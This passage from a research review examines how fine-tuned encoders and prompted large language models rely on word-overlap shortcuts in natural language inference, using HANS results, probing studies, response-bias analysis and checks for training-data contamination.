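An average over constructions can hide gains and losses that cancel out, and passives show a clear loss. After training with 1,215 added pairs, the models answered "entailment" for 67% of the entailed passives and 87% of the non-entailed ones, which is worse than guessing. They may have learned to treat a change in word order as evidence against entailment. The nouns switch order when "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but they stay in the same order in a non-entailed pair such as "The senators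 were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

In the examples that Min and colleagues print, the word order also changes in the other four non-entailed constructions, on which the models improved. But a rule about word order can't be the whole explanation, because the models still accepted most entailed pairs in which the order changes and fewer than 20% of the non-entailed ones. Min and colleagues suggest that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold for passives.

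Training BERT-base on a few hundred extra sentences changed the point at which its accuracy on most of these items rises, so the size of the network did not set that point. Passives are the best candidate for a limit in what the pre-trained network knows, but the experiment shows only that this kind of extra training was not enough for them.

### Knowing a feature and preferring it

Pre-training can also make a model more likely to rely on grammatical features. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separated this tendency from the ability to recognize those features. They pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion.

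They first tested which features each model could recognize by fine-tuning it to classify sentences by a single feature. This was either a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", or a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Most models did this almost perfectly on new kinds of sentences, but models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features.

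Then they made the training data ambiguous. In one task, every sentence with a main verb in "-ing" also contained "the", and no other sentence did, so a rule based on either feature fitted all the labels. The test sentences separated the two features and showed which rule the model had adopted. Models pre-trained on up to a billion words mostly adopted the surface rule, based on "the", even when they could recognize the linguistic feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

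Finally, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences that contradicted the surface rule. More pre-training reduced the number of counterexamples a model needed:

| Pre-training text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not fully at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
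| About 30 billion words | Already partly at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, but the changes may not be abrupt. Each step roughly triples the number of counterexamples, so a gradual change could fit between two steps. They also considered smaller networks when they had less text, to avoid overfitting, so part of the apparent effect of the amount of text may be due to network size.

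Still, the result is a good explanation of why RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base on HANS at nearly the same size. Overlap counterexamples make up less than 0.2% of MNLI, and a model with more pre-training can learn more from so few. This percentage is not directly comparable with those in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, because every sentence in their training data fits one of the competing rules, while the overlap shortcut applies to very few MNLI pairs. This evidence suggests that a model with more pre-training needs fewer counterexamples to abandon the shortcut, and that a model can represent the relevant feature long before it does so.

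### Word overlap remains useful

A model that abandons the shortcut still has to use word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the answer from features that are necessary but not sufficient. The name of a film's director is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good model should give the same answer if the name changes. Word overlap is the second kind of feature. If the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" becomes "The teacher paid the doctor", it no longer follows from a premise about the actor. Even a careful reader has to notice which words match, then work out how they relate to each other.

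The same paper reports that removing features of this kind from a model's internal representation significantly hurts its performance. A model that answers HANS examples correctly should therefore still represent word overlap and combine it with grammar.

How well a model does this depends on the sentences. The next table adds BERT-base and entailed pairs to the earlier comparison of HANS with high-overlap MNLI pairs. The *d*′ values follow from the accuracies.

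| Model | Test items | Entailed | Non-entailed | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% | 1.3 |
| BERT-base | MNLI, high overlap | 96.4% | 82.5% | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% | 3.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, high overlap | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.4 |

BERT-base follows the shortcut on most of HANS, but it correctly labels more than four fifths of the natural non-entailed pairs. Either it never learned "high overlap means entailment" as a general rule, or it had already dropped the rule for most ordinary sentences. It is therefore misleading to call the late rise on HANS the point where a model stops relying on overlap.

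For RoBERTa-large, accuracy on the non-entailed items differs by 37 points between the two tests, but *d*′ hardly differs. The model may be able to tell entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs but lean strongly towards "entailment" on these unfamiliar sentences. Or it may handle some constructions almost perfectly and fail on others. We would need scores for each construction to tell which explanation is right.

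### Information that the output doesn't use

Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this unused ability inside the models. In a fine-tuned BERT, an encoder turns a sentence pair into 768 numbers, and a small classifier turns these into a label. They kept the encoder fixed after fine-tuning on MNLI and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, to separate entailed from non-entailed HANS items using the same 768 numbers.

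| Model | Original classifier, entailed | Original classifier, non-entailed | Probe, all HANS items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 9.6% | 91.1% |
| BERT-base | 97.7% | 32.4% | 95.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.7% | 50.1% | 95.4% |

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, follows the shortcut on nine tenths of the non-entailed items, yet its encoder separates the two classes almost as well as RoBERTa's. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder contains the relevant information and that the classifier's decision boundary is in the wrong place for HANS. They also compared a BERT run that scored 67.6% on HANS with one that scored 52.8%. The probe reached about 95% in both, so they attribute the difference to the classifier.

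If the late rise shows when a model starts to use information it already encodes, a probe would show little or no threshold over the same range. But the probe is trained on HANS labels, and HANS has only 30 templates, so the probe could learn which sentence forms are usually entailed even if the encoder does not represent entailment itself.

As a control, Delbari and Pilehvar gave the items random labels, and the probe then reached only 56%. This rules out memorization of individual items, but the probe may still have recognized templates, because shuffling the labels item by item also breaks the link between template and label. A stricter test would give each template a random label, or train the probe on some templates and test it on others.

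Two of their results do suggest that the probe measures more than surface form. Its accuracy on HANS rose when they fine-tuned BERT on larger shares of MNLI, which would be surprising if the probe only recognized templates that any version of BERT can distinguish. The method also did poorly on PAWS, a set of paraphrase pairs with high word overlap, where a probe on a BERT model trained to compare Quora questions reached 61%, barely above the 57% it reached with random labels.

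Delbari and Pilehvar also tried to remove the cause of the shortcut. They selected 235,000 MNLI pairs so that all three labels were equally common at every level of overlap, and fine-tuned BERT on those. Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose from 32% to 49%, but on the entailment half it fell from 98% to 79%. They take this as evidence that overlap is not the main cause of BERT's failure on HANS. Balancing did make BERT answer "entailment" less often, on 65% of the items instead of 83%. It also lowered *d*′ from about 1.5 to 0.8, possibly because the smaller training set had fewer useful examples.

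### Gradual change behind a sudden one

Studies of small transformers show how a model can make progress that does not yet appear in its output. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers and output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss stayed level for a while and then fell suddenly.

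Because the task is so simple, the researchers knew which inputs the network should attend to for each output. They measured the share of attention on the right positions:

attention progress = Σ_(*i*,*j*)∈Ω |*A*ᵢⱼ| / Σ_(*i*,*j*) |*A*ᵢⱼ|,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention to position *j* when the network computes output *i*, and Ω is the set of correct pairs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the rise came while the loss was barely moving. The loss is a continuous metric, so replacing accuracy with loss would not have revealed the progress.

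During the plateau, the network had already learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number. For the remaining outputs, it tended to repeat the same number. This somewhat resembles a model that has learned the overlap shortcut and gets most MNLI pairs right but hasn't yet learned the harder constructions.

Attention also held the network back. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training, the network learned sooner. When they gave it the attention layer and input embeddings of a fully trained network, the plateau disappeared, but supplying the other trained components did not help. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result in 2026 on their task with sums of random bits. When they steered attention towards the right bits, the loss fell smoothly and almost at once. Without steering, the order in which the network learned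 the output bits varied with the random seed.

These networks started from random values, whereas BERT already has useful attention patterns before it sees any NLI data. Nobody has specified a correct attention pattern for HANS either, so researchers can't measure progress toward one in the same way. The nearest substitute is the probe, which Delbari and Pilehvar applied every 500 steps during fine-tuning. They found that the HANS classes became easier to separate as MNLI accuracy improved. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base keeps improving on HANS for several epochs after its MNLI accuracy levels off. If the probe detects entailment and not just templates, the model may therefore encode much of the information about entailment well before its answers reflect it.

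## Do prompted large language models still use the shortcuts?

BERT learned the NLI task and the overlap shortcut from the same dataset, MNLI. A prompted language model does the task without this training. Its parameters stay fixed, and the prompt contains the question and often a few solved examples. Even if these examples come from MNLI, they can hardly teach the shortcut the way fine-tuning does. Only 0.6% of MNLI pairs have complete word overlap, so eight random examples have about a 5% chance of including such a pair. If a prompted model still uses the shortcut, it must have learned the shortcut in pre-training or in its developers' later training, or picked it up from some other feature of the prompt.

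A prompted model that scores 50% on HANS may have failed to identify the task from the prompt. BERT-base also stays near 50% on HANS, but it gets 84% on MNLI, so it has clearly learned the task in some form. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI when tested with four solved examples in the prompt.

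### Shortcuts from pre-training and from the prompt

There is evidence for both sources. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested models from the LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM families. They found two biases from pre-training that predicted much of how the models answered inference questions. One was memorization of sentences, which should matter less on HANS because a sentence like "The doctor paid the actor" is unlikely to have appeared as a fact in the pre-training data.

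Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) give an example from grammar in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. Like Zhao and colleagues, they had models turn statements into questions. When the models made mistakes, they had usually put the auxiliary verb without a negation first. For example, they would turn "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into a question that starts with "Has". The examples in the prompt didn't support this rule, since half of their verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models favour positive verbs because these are more common in ordinary text.

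The prompt can also supply a shortcut. *DecodingTrust* (2023) describes prompts in which all the examples of one HANS construction had the same label. These misled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for some constructions, such as passives, but examples with relative clauses had little effect. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead, though one set of examples made GPT-4's predictions completely one-sided.

### Ability and response bias in a 530-billion-parameter model

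*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) was one of the first studies to test prompted models on HANS. Researchers at Microsoft and Nvidia compared OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with their own Megatron-Turing model, which has 530 billion. GPT-2 stayed at chance no matter how many examples they put in the prompt. Megatron-Turing did better the longer it was pre-trained, and it scored 70.2% with two examples. It is about 350 times larger than GPT-2 and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't show at what size accuracy starts to rise.

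The examples came from HANS, which makes this test easier than one with MNLI examples. To limit this advantage, the researchers chose only examples whose template differed from the test item's. When they dropped this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples.

The first two examples mostly taught the model how to answer. They raised the combined probability of the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", from 70% to 100%, and reduced a strong initial preference for one of them. The researchers then used two further methods to counter response bias:

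- With two examples that were both entailed, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73%. Such examples make the model answer "entailment" more often, so it had apparently been choosing "non-entailment" too often, the reverse of what the shortcut predicts.
- With more examples and a shifted decision threshold, accuracy reached 78.6%.

A response bias alone gives 50% on HANS, so most of the improvement over chance reflects an ability to tell the items apart. Under the signal detection assumptions used earlier, 70.2% accuracy requires a *d*′ (discrimination) of at least 1.1, and 78.6% requires at least 1.6. The last eight points are harder to explain, because the researchers corrected the bias and changed the number of examples at the same time, and correcting a bias can raise accuracy without changing *d*′.

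They also published the model's accuracy on each of the 30 templates, with 32 examples in the prompt and a correction for bias. These figures average 75.4%, so they probably come from a different setting than the best score. The table groups the templates by heuristic. A positive criterion means the model favours "non-entailment".

| Heuristic | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
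|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The correction brought the criterion close to zero over all the templates together, as intended. But the model still leaned towards "entailment" when the premise contained the hypothesis word for word, and towards "non-entailment" when the words were in a different order, because a single correction for the whole test can't remove biases in opposite directions.

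The Megatron-Turing model handled passives well, scoring 95% on the non-entailed ones and 75% on the entailed ones. Passives were the construction that extra training on swapped sentences failed to fix for BERT-base. But Megatron-Turing accepted only 46% of the entailed overlap items with conjunctions, such as "The artist admired the professors and the manager" and "The artist admired the manager". Its lowest score was 26%, on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". People also tend to misread this kind of sentence at first.

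### The three shortcuts do not disappear together

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, a prompt with 16 MNLI examples. The model scored 75.3% on HANS, about the same as a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (77.1%) and slightly better than BERT-large (71.4%). Si and colleagues emphasize that GPT-3's HANS score was only 2.3 points below its MNLI score, while RoBERTa's was 12 points below. But GPT-3's gap is small mainly because it scored only 77.6% on MNLI, compared with RoBERTa's 89.1%.

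GPT-3's accuracy varied widely across the three heuristics. On the non-entailed items, it scored 96.9% for lexical overlap, 53.7% for subsequence and 42.2% for constituent. On the entailed items, it scored 84% to 88% for each. Together, these scores imply a *d*′ of about 3.0 for lexical overlap and about 1 for the other two. Si and colleagues think the remaining biases most likely come from pre-training.

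Mueller and colleagues found similar differences in most of the ten models they tested in 2023. Their prompts contained eight MNLI examples and asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". They tested 100 items for each combination of heuristic and label. In the table, the entailment column gives accuracy averaged across the three heuristics, and the other columns give accuracy on non-entailed items.

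| Model | Entailment half | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 58% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 99% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 99% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 82% | 27% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| PaLM, 540B | 98% | 97% | 57% | 27% |
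| Flan-PaLM, 540B | 100% | 78% | 36% | 3% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 94% | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| CodeLlama, 34B | 89% | 96% | 56% | 55% |

All ten models did best on lexical overlap, and several had almost completely overcome that shortcut while still following one or both of the others on many items. So models don't stop using all three shortcuts at the same point. A model may also stop using a single shortcut on some templates before others. GPT-4's 49% on constituent items could mean that it got two or three of the five templates entirely right and failed on the rest, but the published scores don't separate the templates.

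Fine-tuned BERT models also improve first on lexical overlap. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the counterexamples in MNLI, most of which are of that type. In *UNMASK*, the most effective training method against shortcuts likewise raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items to 55% for lexical overlap, but only to 19% for subsequence and 35% for constituent. Eight or 16 MNLI examples in a prompt can't supply as many counterexamples as fine-tuning does, so the pattern in prompted models needs another explanation. The Megatron-Turing researchers suggest that the overlap shortcut is easier to resist because a hypothesis looks less like its premise when the words are in a different order.

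Accuracy on the non-entailed items alone can make a weak model look strong. Text-davinci-001 got 85% of the non-entailed constituent items right, far more than GPT-4. But it also rejected 41% of the entailed ones, while GPT-4 rejected 2%. On these items, *d*′ is about 1.3 for text-davinci-001 and 2.0 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was probably better at telling entailed from non-entailed items and more inclined to answer "yes".

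Size explains little of the variation in the table. Flan-PaLM had extra training on instructions and did worse than PaLM on all three kinds of non-entailed items, although the two models have the same number of parameters. Instruction data often includes NLI datasets, so this training may have strengthened the shortcut. CodeLlama, with half as many parameters as Llama 2, scored twice as high on the constituent items but lower on the subsequence items. Mueller and colleagues found that models trained on a lot of program code were better at turning statements into questions but had no consistent advantage on HANS.

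The wording of the question and the choice of examples can also change a model's apparent reliance on a shortcut as much as switching models can. Both studies tested code-davinci-002 with MNLI examples, yet it averaged 75.3% in one and 86.5% in the other. On non-entailed constituent items, it scored 42% and 74%. Samples of 100 items are noisy, but a gap of 32 points is too large to be mainly noise.

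### Written reasoning made models answer "yes" more often

Mueller and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompts, which had helped PaLM on most of the inverse scaling tasks. Before the answer, each solved example now described the sentences' grammar, such as which noun was the subject. The models had to write a similar description for each test item.

Accuracy on the non-entailed items fell for eight of the ten models. Mueller and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can make models rely more on the heuristics. The next table shows five of these eight models, with *d*′ calculated from their average accuracies on the two halves.

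| Model | Entailed: without → with reasoning | Non-entailed: without → with reasoning | *d*′: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% → 97% | 81% → 59% | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% → 97% | 91% → 57% | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97% → 97% | 64% → 58% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| PaLM | 98% → 99% | 60% → 55% | 2.3 → 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 94% → 98% | 68% → 51% | 2.0 → 2.1 |

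Discrimination hardly changed in these models. They mostly became more likely to answer "yes". HANS can't show whether this was a stronger overlap shortcut or a general preference for "yes", because all of its items have complete overlap. Testing the same prompts on pairs with little overlap would distinguish these explanations. If a model also answered "yes" more often on those pairs, the shortcut would not be the reason.

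Other models changed in different ways. Text-davinci-001 went from 82% to 2% on the non-entailed items and from 58% to 99% on the entailed ones, so it too lost most of its ability to tell them apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below 10% on both halves. It probably failed to produce usable answers, because a model that gives the same answer to every item would get one half right. CodeLlama improved on the non-entailed items, from 69% to 79%, but fell from 89% to 68% on the entailed ones.

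These results are weak evidence about today's reasoning models. The 2023 models imitated a few handwritten grammar descriptions, whereas developers now train models to reason at length before answering.

### Scores from newer models

Madaan and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models on HANS. All six did rather poorly without examples in the prompt. One example helped considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better in both families.

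The same researchers measured how steadily their two models improved during pre-training. On their scale, 1 means that every later copy of the model beat every earlier one, and 0 means no trend. For HANS accuracy, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.32 and the 70-billion-parameter model 0.57. For the log-likelihood of the correct answer, a continuous measure, they scored 0.46 and 0.63. So the smaller model's log-likelihood improved somewhat more steadily than its accuracy, which stayed at chance. This may not mean that the model got better at inference, because the log-likelihood also rises when a model learns to answer with one of the permitted letters.

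In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, whether given no examples or five, and about 90% on MNLI. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who did what to whom, HANS accuracy rose to 87% but MNLI accuracy fell to 75%. With the graphs, GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" on 1,759 more HANS items. The five-point gain corresponds to about 1,500 items, so most of these additional answers must have been correct.

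Min and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the graphs improved GPT-4o's understanding. They found that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, which makes the model reject more pairs. This hurts performance on MNLI but helps on HANS if the model already accepts too many pairs. The change would then be another shift in response bias, though confirming this would require separate scores for the two halves of HANS.

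Small models can still perform close to chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, using solved examples in the prompt. The researchers had identified attention heads that help the model connect a word to a gap elsewhere in the sentence, as in "the actor who the judge saw". Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised accuracy to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. Both changes were in the expected direction but small.

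Model size is a poor guide to performance here as well. In Delaunay's test of 300 HANS items, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 89%, higher than GPT-4o's score on the full set. The two tests used different prompts and different proportions of the three heuristics, so the scores don't establish which model is better, but they suggest that a high score no longer requires a very large model.

A search found no HANS scores for reasoning models or for the leading models of 2026. The 2023 scores for GPT-4 and PaLM don't show how these models would perform, because AI has improved a great deal since then.

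The nearest evidence concerns a different distractor, the plausibility of the conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether a conclusion follows from two statements. A valid conclusion can be implausible, as in "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly", and a model that judges plausibility instead of logic will get such items wrong. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B matched plausibility only about half the time, as expected if the models ignore it.

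By contrast, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 gave answers that matched plausibility more often than logic. The answers of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched logic only slightly more often than plausibility, although the model is larger than GPT-OSS-20B. Some recent models can clearly ignore a misleading cue, but the logical structure is explicit in a syllogism, while in HANS it is implicit in the grammar of a sentence.

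Newer NLI datasets also try to control for word overlap. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports how well a simple rule predicts its labels. The rule assigns entailment to the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction to those in the middle and neutral to those with the least. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the hard version. The overlap shortcut is therefore less useful on the hard version, but a model could still fail there because it lacks the cultural knowledge.

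Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that word overlap still affects how similar a model's internal representations of two texts are, at every depth and across architectures and training methods. This does not show that the models use the shortcut in their answers, since correct answers also depend on word overlap.

### Has HANS entered the training data?

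HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score from a recent model could partly reflect training on its items. There is very little direct evidence for this. Mueller and colleagues mention a response from Google's chatbot Bard stating that it had seen datasets like HANS, but chatbots' statements about their own training are often false.

Before pre-training, the Megatron-Turing researchers removed text that matched their test sets from the training data. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of their own two models for eight-token sequences from HANS and found almost none. Neither check covers GPT-4o, Qwen 3.5 or other companies' models.

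A search for eight-token matches can also miss HANS items, because many HANS sentences are shorter than eight tokens. "The lawyer danced", for example, would match only if the surrounding text were also the same.

A model could also gain an advantage on HANS without having seen the exact test items. When McCoy and his colleagues fine-tuned BERT on new sentences from the HANS templates, it reached 100% on the test set. A language model could gain in the same way from the HANS training set, published examples or synthetic data based on the templates. Testing it on new sentences from the same templates would not reveal this. A better check would test the model on constructions that HANS does not contain and compare the results with its HANS score.
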